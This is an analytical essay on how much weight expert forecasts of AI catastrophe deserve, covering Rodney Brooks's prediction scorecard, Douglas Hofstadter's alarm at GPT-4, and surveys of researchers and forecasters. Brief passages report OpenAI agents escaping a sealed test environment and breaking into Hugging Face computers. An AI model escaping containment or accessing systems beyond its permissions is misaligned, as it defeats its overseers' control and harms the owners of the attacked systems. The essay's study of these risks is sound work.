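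Brooks says that nobody knows how to build AGI, so its properties are completely unknown, and that people who call it all-powerful are arguing from faith. The same argument counts against his own confidence, because if AGI's properties are unknown, he can't know that it won't be hostile.

In 2017, Brooks did think people should worry about others using technology, including AI, for malevolent purposes. He still opposed special controls on AI because he thought it gave such people no particular advantage. Someone could build swarms of killer drones without AI, so he wanted governments to ban weapons based on what they do, not on whether they use AI. He challenged supporters of regulation to name one person who would have to behave differently under it. Russell's proposal for certification and Etzioni's proposal to limit agents' access both meet that challenge, since developers would have to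 change what they do.

Experienced roboticists disagree about Brooks's view. Noel Sharkey shares his doubts about extinction, but Ronald Arkin, another behavior-based roboticist, signed the 2023 statement.

### Hands, touch and old equipment

Brooks started building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992, and he thinks the companies now spending billions on them are making a basic mistake. He distinguishes a situated machine, which responds to the current state of the world, from an embodied one, whose body exerts forces and senses the results. A talking robot face can be situated with hardly any embodiment, but a robot that helps an old man out of the bath needs both, because it has to sense his weight shift and push back with the right amount of force.

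Companies try to teach robots dexterity mostly from pictures of people doing things. A picture of a hand lifting a glass doesn't show how hard the fingers press. People can also pick up objects they can't see and sort several small ones in one hand. Brooks says no humanoid company has shown its robots doing this. He concludes that the companies are collecting the wrong data and training their robots as though they were "just apps with legs and arms."

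Walking also makes humanoid robots dangerous. Brooks estimates that this danger grows with roughly the cube of a robot's weight, so one twice as heavy is about eight times as dangerous. Makers have turned to light robots, but these are too weak to hold up an elderly person, which is one of the main jobs people want humanoids for.

Fernholz reports in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics* that Brooks likes to find something everyone in a field assumes and "negate that thing." This is a good way to find neglected research, but a riskier way to forecast because many shared assumptions are true.

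Even machines that work take a long time to spread. Brooks has seen factory computers still running Windows 3.0, which was released in 1990, and in 2017 the US Air Force was still flying bombers built in the early 1960s. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks adds a contribution from his own research that took thirty years to start becoming practical and now helps guide drones.

Brooks (2026) generalizes from such cases in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He argues that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, though hype can appear within months. Large-scale use typically takes another 20 years or more, even for software, and a technology needs over 50 years of such use to reshape the economy. His software example is the free operating system Linux, which dates from 1991 but which Microsoft did not adopt until 2012.

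The rule fits companies that must reorganize their work around a new tool, but it fits language models less well. Anyone with a browser can use a new model the day it comes out, and the computers it runs on already exist. Brooks chose his examples to illustrate slow adoption, so they can't show how often a technology spreads quickly.

### The scorecard

In *My Dated Predictions*, published on January 1, 2018, Brooks gave years for the developments he expected in self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He later explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that hype had convinced people that things they feared or wanted, such as the end of truck driving or a refuge on Mars, were about to happen.

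"NET 2028" means that something will happen no earlier than 2028, and "BY 2028" that it will happen by then. "NIML" stands for "not in my lifetime," which he defines as not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He promised to mark the predictions every January until then. These are some of the results as of July 2026:

| Prediction | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Language models, in 2023; he marks it right |
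| Driverless taxis between any two points in part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo seemed to offer this by the end of 2024; he disputes that it counts |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025; he has called it right early |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025; called right early |
| A robot carries a package from a van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No demonstration yet; called right early |
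| Two companies launch people into orbit on US rockets | BY 2022 | SpaceX did in 2020, but Boeing not until 2024; wrong |
| Cargo lands on Mars for people to use later | NET 2026 | Nobody has launched any; right |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |

Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. He admits that 2023 was a lucky date for the "next big thing" and that he had no idea it would be language models. A strict judge might not count that prediction as correct, because it was for something beyond deep learning and language models are deep neural networks.

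The taxi prediction is the most debatable. At the start of 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he had predicted would not arrive before 2032. He doesn't count this as a miss, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. He puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing" and wants credit for accuracy in them.

His objection has substance. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars sent its staff more requests for confirmation than they could quickly answer, and stopped cars blocked intersections. Waymo also often drops Brooks somewhere other than his house, so passengers don't fully control where they get out. Still, most people in 2018 would have called a taxi with nobody at the wheel driverless, and a neutral judge might well mark the entry wrong.

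He is frank about other errors. He nearly predicted when Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but left the prediction out because he knew nothing about how Bitcoin is priced. He also failed to foresee the success of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later. The total grew by about 38% a year throughout that period. This miss is awkward for him because he had warned people against expecting either exponential growth or fast deployment, and the use of Falcon 9, which is heavy physical equipment, grew exponentially.

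On July 26, 2026, Brooks retired the long prediction tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). He judged seven predictions before their due dates, leaving 19 open, none due before 2030. His yearly reviews will continue and will also cover *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, a set he made in March 2025 that runs to January 1, 2036. There he predicts that robots' usable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands," and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to have near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. He also predicts that language models will need "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in," and that the arms races will be over that mechanism.

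### What eight uneventful years prove

A run of correct "not yet" predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a skeptic and an optimist forecast the same invention. Each year the skeptic gives a 98% chance that it won't arrive, and the optimist gives 90%. If eight years pass without it, the skeptic gave that outcome a probability of 0.98⁸, or 85%, and the optimist gave it 0.90⁸, or 43%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favors the skeptic, is 85 divided by 43, or about 2. Someone who trusted them equally at the start should now favor the skeptic by only two to one, and would need about 27 uneventful years in total to reach ten to one.

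| Optimist's yearly chance of "not yet" | Chance the optimist gave to eight uneventful years | Ratio in the skeptic's favor |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 43% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 6% | 15 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 218 |

The company leaders Brooks often criticizes belong near the bottom of this table or below it. He collected 20 forecasts about self-driving cars, most of them by executives. He says none of the 18 that had come due by January 2026 had come true. His record is strong evidence against people who promised a technology within a few years, but weak evidence against someone who gave it a 10% chance of arriving each year.

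A single event can also outweigh many years in which nothing happened. If the invention arrives in the ninth year, and the optimist had given that a 10% chance and the skeptic 2%, the result favors the optimist by a factor of 5. This more than cancels the skeptic's advantage from the previous eight years.

Brooks's predictions are far from independent, so together they are weaker evidence for his view than the same number of independent predictions would be. Ten independent predictions with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would favor him by about a thousand to one. But delivery robots, robots that care for the elderly and driverless taxis all depend on machines coping with cluttered places full of people, so a delay in solving that one problem makes many of his predictions come true together. Predicting that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date is also safe in industries that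 habitually promise too much, because only early success can prove the prediction wrong.

Brooks's record gives little evidence on the main questions about catastrophe. No entry in the three tables concerns hostile AI, weapons, cyberattacks or extinction. Of the 14 entries on robotics and AI, six are about what researchers, journalists or investors would come to think, four are about physical tasks, and four are about machines that converse or have something like the mind of a mouse, a dog or a six-year-old.

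Some of Brooks's claims about cognition are not in his prediction tables, and these have held up less well. In 2018 he wrote that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come," meaning separate systems for separate problems. A single language model now translates, writes programs and proves theorems. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that "we are not on the verge of" eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists with AI programs. These claims have no dates, and they concern work in which AI has since advanced fastest, though Brooks could fairly answer that the jobs still exist.

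In Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, Brooks says that language models "don't know what's true" and warns of the fear of looking like a "wimpy techno-pessimist." That fear may explain why some experts don't voice their doubts, but it isn't evidence that the doubts are right.

### Harms that need no robots

Slow deployment is a good reason to doubt one sort of catastrophe, in which machines no longer need people at all. They would have to mine metals, repair power stations and build more machines, and today's robots can't reliably deliver a parcel. An AI that killed everyone in the near future would soon lose its electricity. But that would deter only an AI that plans ahead and aims to keep running. A careless system, or a person using AI to kill, might act without regard to what happened afterwards.

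Brooks's doubts about dexterity have little effect on the probability of AGI by a given date if AGI means matching people at intellectual tasks. They also matter less wherever people can do the physical work. A group trying to make a pathogen would do the laboratory work itself and need only advice from the AI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed no dexterity, because the computers they attacked were already running and connected.

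The slow replacement of equipment can even help an attacker. One maker of factory controllers told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. If an AI found a flaw in such a controller, a criminal could exploit it the same day, while the owners might take years to fix it. Some old equipment is safer, since Brooks notes that factory cables often run directly between machines and don't form an open network. An attacker would have to get inside the building to reach those machines.

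Brooks comes closest to addressing this danger in his prediction about mechanisms for boxing in language models. OpenAI's agents escaped from one such mechanism, a sealed test environment. Brooks doesn't predict whether these mechanisms will work, so he could mark his prediction correct in 2036 either way.

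## Douglas Hofstadter and other skeptics whom GPT-4 alarmed

Unlike Rodney Brooks, who thought his predictions had held up well, Douglas Hofstadter said soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. He had never thought machine intelligence impossible, but he had expected it to take hundreds of years, and he had a theory of the mind that explained why.

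### Analogies and strange loops

Hofstadter believes people think by making analogies. In his *Presidential Lectures* essay, he objects to treating analogy as one special kind of reasoning, because he considers it the basis of all the others. According to the abstract of a lecture he gave in 2006 (MillerComm Lecture Series' *Analogy as the Core of Cognition*), every concept grows out of analogies that go back to early childhood, and a thought is the winner of a contest among many unconscious analogy-makers. In one of his puzzles, ABC changes to ABD, and the solver has to change XYZ in the same way. Replacing the last letter with the next one doesn't work, because nothing follows Z. A person may then notice that XYZ is like ABC seen from the other end of the alphabet, and answer WYZ.

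Hofstadter bases his account of the self on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had designed a formal system so that no statement in it could refer to itself. Gödel gave every symbol in the system a number, so that a statement about numbers could also be read as a statement about formulas. He then built a formula that in effect means "This formula has no proof in this system." Hofstadter thinks something similar happens in a brain. At one level it consists of molecules, and at another it has symbols for things in the world, including a symbol for itself. He calls this a strange loop and thinks the word "I" refers to it.

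A language model seems to have nothing of the kind. Signals pass through its layers in only one direction while it computes the next word. Hofstadter did not expect such a network to produce deep thought.

### Trick sentences and trick questions

For years, Hofstadter's tests supported his skepticism. In 2018 he had Google Translate put into French a remark about a couple who have two of everything, "his car and her car, his towels and her towels" (*Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation*, 2018). The French word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not the owner, so both cars become *sa voiture*. The program wrote that twice, so the translation no longer showed that each person had a car. A person who pictures the couple sees the problem and adds a word or two to say whose car is whose.

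In 2022 Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender put nonsense questions to GPT-3. Its answers included that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast and that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter called the system "cluelessly clueless," meaning it had no idea that it had no idea. He thought a machine that knew itself well enough to be conscious was at least decades away, but added that his record as a forecaster was poor.

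*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on LessWrong, replied that GPT-3 had been playing along with the nonsense questions. When people told it that some questions might be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real," it often did. One commenter defended Hofstadter's version as the fairer test. If only one question in 10,000 is normally nonsense, a system needs evidence that favors nonsense by about 40,000 to one to be 80% sure that a question is nonsense. If the instructions suggest that a third of the questions are nonsense, eight to one is enough, and crude clues such as "Egypt" next to "transported" might supply that.

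This is a good defense of the test, but it also makes ChatGPT's result more impressive. ChatGPT came out a few months after the essay and reportedly handled Hofstadter's questions without any hint.

### What collapsed

Hofstadter described his change of mind in a podcast interview in June 2023 (Kim, *Doug Hofstadter*). He had grown up with computers so rigid that one typing error ruined a program. He had expected machines to approach human intelligence slowly and never pass it. He now thought they might soon be far more intelligent than people. Part of him thought "soon" meant five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

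Hofstadter's argument for taking the machines seriously came from his own theory. In the 1960s he had written a program that strung words together at random within the rules of grammar. He decided that its words meant nothing, because they did not track anything in the world. Chatbots' words mostly do, although he had just seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n = 1. He reasoned that if the words have meaning, there are ideas behind them; if there are ideas, there is thinking; and thinking brings some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down we were.

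The last step is the weakest because it rests on his view that all thinking involves some consciousness. The earlier steps matter more for the risk, since a machine can outwit people without being conscious.

Hofstadter said it made no sense to him that a one-way network could do this. Part of the answer is that a language model adds each word to the text and then processes the text again before choosing the next. This feedback forms a loop, though a much simpler one than Hofstadter had in mind. A network with 100 layers takes 100 steps to choose one word, but over a thousand words it can carry out a chain of 100,000 steps. Reasoning models exploit this by generating long notes before they answer.

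### Three fears

Hofstadter called the prospect "terrifying" and said he thought about it practically every day. He had at least three fears, which have different implications for estimating the risk of catastrophe.

One is that AI destroys humanity. He said it was not clear that this would happen, but it was "certainly conceivable." He did not describe how it might happen or give odds, so, like Pearl, he ruled out only a probability of zero.

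He spent more time on the fear that AI makes humanity insignificant. He said machines might become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. That comparison doesn't imply extinction, since cockroaches are doing well. But he also spoke of handing the baton to our successors, which would be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense if it meant permanently losing control of the future. He said he could accept such a change over hundreds of years, but he was frightened that it seemed to be happening in a few years.

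Hofstadter's remaining fear is that the mind is shallower than he thought. He told Kim that perhaps the mind was not so "impenetrably complex" after all, and that he felt diminished. The mind could be shallower than he thought even if every AI system were harmless and obedient, so this fear should not count toward an estimate of p(doom).

It may also be less well founded than the other two. In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, a post from November 2026, Neuroskeptic distinguishes explanations that deflate a phenomenon, by showing it is simpler than it looked, from those that don't. The explanation of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, is deflating because ELIZA kept up a conversation mostly by rewording what people typed. The recipe for a modern language model is fairly short, but it produces a network with billions of adjustable connections, shaped by the writing of a large part of humanity, so if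 minds work like that, they are not simple.

The way language models are built does count against the strange loop, at least as something engineers would have to design. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) points out that nobody built self-reference into these systems. They can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem because they can discuss almost anything, just as an ordinary computer can run a program on that program's own code. A follower of Hofstadter could answer that the loop emerges during training, and that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* never said anyone would have to put it there. Aaronson doubts that people who didn't grow up on the book would find this a useful way to think about language models. He leaves open whether self-reference has something to do with consciousness.

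### He was already terrified in 2014

Hofstadter already feared AI before the 2023 interview that news reports presented as a conversion. In her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, Melanie Mitchell describes a meeting in May 2014 at which he mystified about 20 Google engineers by telling them, "I am terrified. Terrified."

His doubts had started with chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Music upset him more. A program called EMI composed a Chopin-style mazurka. Hofstadter had a pianist play it alongside a real one at the Eastman School of Music, and many of the faculty took the program's piece for the Chopin. Mitchell concluded that he mainly feared minds would turn out to be a "bag of tricks." He also told her that people might end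 up as "relics."

So two of the three fears were at least nine years old by 2023. Hofstadter's dismissive essays of 2018 and 2022 don't contradict them, because a person can find current systems hollow and still dread later ones. The new element in 2023 was the timing. That July, he told the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks that ChatGPT was "jumping through hoops I would never have imagined it could."

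### What he has said since

Hofstadter published two essays in *The Atlantic* the same month, in a very different tone. A reader had sent him a piece that GPT-4 had written in his voice about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called it "a travesty from top to bottom," according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) reproduces a passage in which he described language models as "repellent and threatening to humanity." The reason he gives is that they flood the world with fakery, so the phrase is not a warning of extinction, though it reads like one out of context. He also feared that people would come to rely on systems with no experience of the world.

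*Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late*, Hofstadter's essay in The Atlantic, opens with the remark that the scariest thing about AI is the singularity, but the rest is about people who will no longer bother to learn Chinese. He writes that translation machines have "no inner life of their own," though he had told Kim weeks before that chatbots might have some degree of consciousness. In 2018 he had complained that machine translation got the meaning wrong, but by 2023 his complaint was that its text was "slick but soulless."

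Hofstadter has remained skeptical about machine consciousness. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus reprints a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who thought a chatbot had become conscious. Hofstadter had received dozens of similar emails. He found nothing in the chatbot's text that resembled genuine thinking, and thought the chatbot was recycling science fiction about conscious robots.

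Hofstadter has remained frightened. In June 2025 he compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator (Horgan, *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*). He considered a singularity "very possible" but would not say when. Around 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether our machine successors would count as "us." A few years later he changed the date to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering about 2033.

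Those two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a system can be empty inside and still take over the work that people value. Hofstadter (2026) writes about that loss in his latest essay, *Why Learning a Language Still Matters*. He describes emails in flawless English from Chinese readers who had used AI, and says the emails made him feel further from the writers. He doesn't mention extinction in the essay.

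### Knuth's shock

Donald Knuth of Stanford, who won the Turing Award in 1974 and has been writing *The Art of Computer Programming* since the 1960s, was also astonished, but he enjoyed it. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) opens with "Shock! Shock!" because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had worked on for several weeks.

The problem involves a cube of m × m × m points. Three one-way arrows leave each point, and each raises a different coordinate by one, wrapping around at the edge. The task is to divide all the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. When m is 3, there are 81 arrows to divide into three round trips of 27 points. Knuth had solved that case, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for every size from 4 to 16, but neither had a general rule.

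Stappers gave the problem to Claude. It tried simple formulas, brute-force search and several ideas that failed. On its 31st attempt, about an hour in, it found a rule that worked for the odd sizes it tested. Stappers checked the rule up to size 101, and Knuth proved that it works for all odd sizes. Claude needed reminders to keep notes. It got stuck on even sizes and eventually could no longer run its own programs properly. Within days another user got a construction for even sizes from an OpenAI model, and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof that it works, which Knuth calls "apparently flawless."

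Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions of generative AI "one of these days," but he did not mention danger. He and Hofstadter both found that machines could do something they had not expected. Knuth felt joy and Hofstadter felt terror, so their emotions are better evidence about the two men than about the risk.

Other skeptics have changed their minds about different things:

| Scientist | What prompted the change | What changed | Chance of AI catastrophe |
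|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Fluent chatbots | How soon machines might surpass people | "Conceivable"; no figure |
| Knuth | A solved mathematical problem | His opinion of generative AI | Not mentioned |
| Pearl | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | What a machine can learn from text | Possible; no figure |
| Aaronson | Escaped agents and famous proofs | How seriously to take Yudkowsky | No new figure |
| Marcus | Elon Musk's conduct | How much harm careless people could do | From under 1% to about 3% |

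Only Marcus changed a number, and he is the one whose opinion of language models stayed the same.

### What a reversal is worth

People give extra weight to a skeptic who becomes alarmed, and up to a point they should. Suppose a skeptic has a 20% chance of becoming alarmed if the danger is serious and a 5% chance if it is slight. His alarm then multiplies the odds of serious danger by four. Now suppose someone who has always been alarmed would have a 95% chance of being alarmed if the danger is serious and a 90% chance if it is slight. His alarm multiplies the odds by less than 1.1.

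But nobody chose Hofstadter in advance. If there are 20 prominent skeptics, each with those chances of becoming alarmed, at least one will become alarmed about 99% of the time if the danger is serious and 64% of the time if it is slight. Hearing that some famous skeptic has changed his mind therefore multiplies the odds that the danger is serious by only about 1.5. We would learn more by counting how many of the 20 changed their minds and how many, like Brooks and Jordan, didn't.

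Hofstadter's alarm is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. He had been frightened in private for years, so he was not simply overcoming a skeptic's bias. He was also reacting to what chatbots could do, which everyone else could see. Anyone who has already taken GPT-4's abilities into account shouldn't count them again because they shocked Hofstadter. His shock was also large partly because his earlier forecast was so far off. Someone who had expected human-level AI in 30 years would have had to revise their forecast much less.

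Hofstadter has studied analogy for decades, and he was conceding a point against his own theory when he told David Brooks that AI was now thinking by analogy all the time. Because he is an expert on the subject, his concession is a reason to raise P(AGI by T). He offered no new argument about whether such machines would turn on people or escape their control, so he gave no reason to change P(catastrophe given AGI).

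David Brooks wrote that the call had shaken him, and that he believed AI was only a tool "a lot less fervently" than he had a week earlier. Mitchell learned much of her approach from Hofstadter and had known about his fears since at least 2014, but she did not come to share them. In August 2026 she was still explaining in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* why AI doesn't think or reason as people do. Her view is also relevant to anyone who gives weight to Hofstadter's alarm.

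## What weight expert judgments of AI catastrophe deserve

Hofstadter supervised Mitchell's doctorate, and they have studied the same questions for decades, but he is terrified of AI and she is not. A reader who wants to defer to an eminent scientist needs some basis other than eminence to choose between them.

### What eminence is evidence of

A scientist who wins a Turing Award or writes a standard textbook has shown that they understand how some kind of system works. That understanding helps them judge arguments about mechanisms, such as whether a robot in Russell's off-switch game would defer to a person. But other people can check the premises of those arguments, so readers rarely need to take the scientist's word for them.

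Predicting when AI will reach a milestone is a different skill, and AI experts don't seem to be especially good at it. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Another group was asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That is nearly the same event, but this second group's combined forecast didn't reach an even chance until 2116.

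Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe also requires judging how societies fail, including whether a company will ignore a warning or a regulator will act in time. A career in computer science is poor preparation for that, and foreign policy experts know more about it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026), almost all of the experts surveyed agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI. But they may know little about how an AI system would escape control, so nobody is an expert on the whole question.

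### Should we defer to senior outsiders?

People who have worked on AI for forty years have seen several methods raise hopes and then disappoint. They also know subjects that a specialist in neural networks may never have studied, such as incentives, which Jordan works on. But long experience of false alarms can make people slow to recognize a real one. This may partly explain why so few Fellows in Etzioni's 2016 poll expected superintelligence within 25 years.

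Most senior outsiders also have less money at stake than the people who run AI companies. But it is hard to tell whether the companies' interests lead their staff to overstate or understate the danger in public, since talk of danger can make a product sound powerful but can also bring regulation. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If he is right, it would be a mistake to dismiss the companies' public warnings as salesmanship. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Some of the outsiders have financial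 interests too, since Barak works for OpenAI and Musk's side paid Russell to testify.

One reason not to defer to outsiders is that most of them can't examine a model before its release or watch how it behaves in training. This weakens their claims about what the newest models can do, and several outsiders have made such claims and been proved wrong within a few years. Lack of access matters less for judging the risk as a whole, because people who have had access also disagree about it. Aaronson and Barak have both worked inside OpenAI, but Aaronson now praises Yudkowsky, while Barak finds bounded misalignment encouraging.

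Another reason is that many outsiders have spent their careers on a rival method. Marcus thinks AI needs symbols, Pearl thinks it needs causal models, and Brooks thinks robots need a sense of touch. Each works on the ingredient he says is missing, so we should discount their judgments that language models can't reach AGI. But deep learning researchers are biased toward their own method too, and a researcher's attachment to a method doesn't determine how dangerous he thinks AI is. Pearl thinks his own method could help produce AGI, and he is frightened of the result.

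The remaining worry is that famous experts may hold to a position to protect their reputations, since becoming more or less alarmed means admitting a mistake in public. Yet Aaronson, Pearl and Hofstadter all admitted to large mistakes. Public figures also leave a record that others can check, as Brooks does deliberately with his scorecard.

For these reasons, senior outsiders are a good source of arguments and objections but a poor source of probabilities. Asking many people the same question is a better way to estimate probabilities.

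### What larger groups say

Grace's survey is the largest of its kind to ask about extinction. In October 2023, her team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The invitation didn't mention risk. The team randomly gave each person one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment."

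The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked fewer people but required more work from each. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various threats and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants tried to persuade one another and could revise their forecasts.

| Who answered | Event caused by AI | By when | Median |
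|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers | The same | Within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers | The same, because people can't control AI | No date | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 12% |
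| Superforecasters | The same | 2100 | 2.1% |

The researchers' answers are inconsistent. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. The researchers probably pictured a specific story when asked about control but not when asked the general question.

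The median also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. On the general question, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. The median reflects a typical researcher's view, but readers should adopt the mean if they think one of the researchers is right and have no idea which.

A common objection is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers it by checking the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so enthusiasts for the topic did not produce the result. But the 5% is less impressive as expert judgment when people who had hardly considered the question gave the same figure as everyone else.

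Wording may matter even more when the true estimate is tiny. In a related study, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before asking about AI. The graduates' estimates of existential risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that this result has been found only once, and that someone who means one in a million would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a reasonable argument that people who answered 5% meant it, but it doesn't show that their estimate is accurate.

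Respondents to the 2023 survey also read a summary of Russell's central argument. Afterward, 54% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in AI, and 57% thought it harder than other problems, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. Most were also much less senior than Russell, with a median of five years in their area.

None of these surveys isolates researchers outside deep learning. In the closest comparison, people who had published at the two main machine learning conferences answered very similarly to the full sample, which included venues covering a wider range of AI. That suggests a researcher's subfield makes little difference, although deep learning was common at all of these venues by 2023.

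Researchers' opinions may have shifted since 2023, when about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, and someone might want to slow down because of lost jobs, so the change does not measure how many expect extinction.

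### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly published machine learning researchers, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated, and believed people could always switch off a misbehaving system. The other expected advanced systems to develop their own drives, including self-preservation.

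The clusters overlapped more than you would expect from their labels. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about AI safety. Many did not know the term "instrumental convergence," which covers Russell's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. (Field reports in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but his table implies that at least 37% knew something about it.) He infers that better explanations would change minds, and they might, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety. Also, most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a fellowship program he belonged to.

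Mitchell, Brooks, Marcus and Barak know the argument for doom and reject a premise, so ignorance can't explain the disagreements among the famous scientists. Mitchell answered Russell's argument in print in 2019, and the other three have written at length about the case for doom.

### What track records show

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that a good rule was to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

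Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Less than two years later, Alpöge and Claude developed a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted anything like the mathematical results of 2026, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy." Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

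He chose which forecasts to score, and most of them concern benchmarks or revenue. But the tournament, whose organizers fixed their questions in 2022, points the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts with outcomes on the 38 questions that had come due. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

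| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio in the experts' favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts by about 65 to one. But they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the real ratio is much closer to the ratio for a single result.

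The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but that may overstate their skill. Perhaps people who work on a technology generally expect more of it. The experts were also more optimistic about green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

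Superforecasters have since moved toward the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from a standing panel in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. Because the median dates assume AGI arrives this century, the expert figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%.

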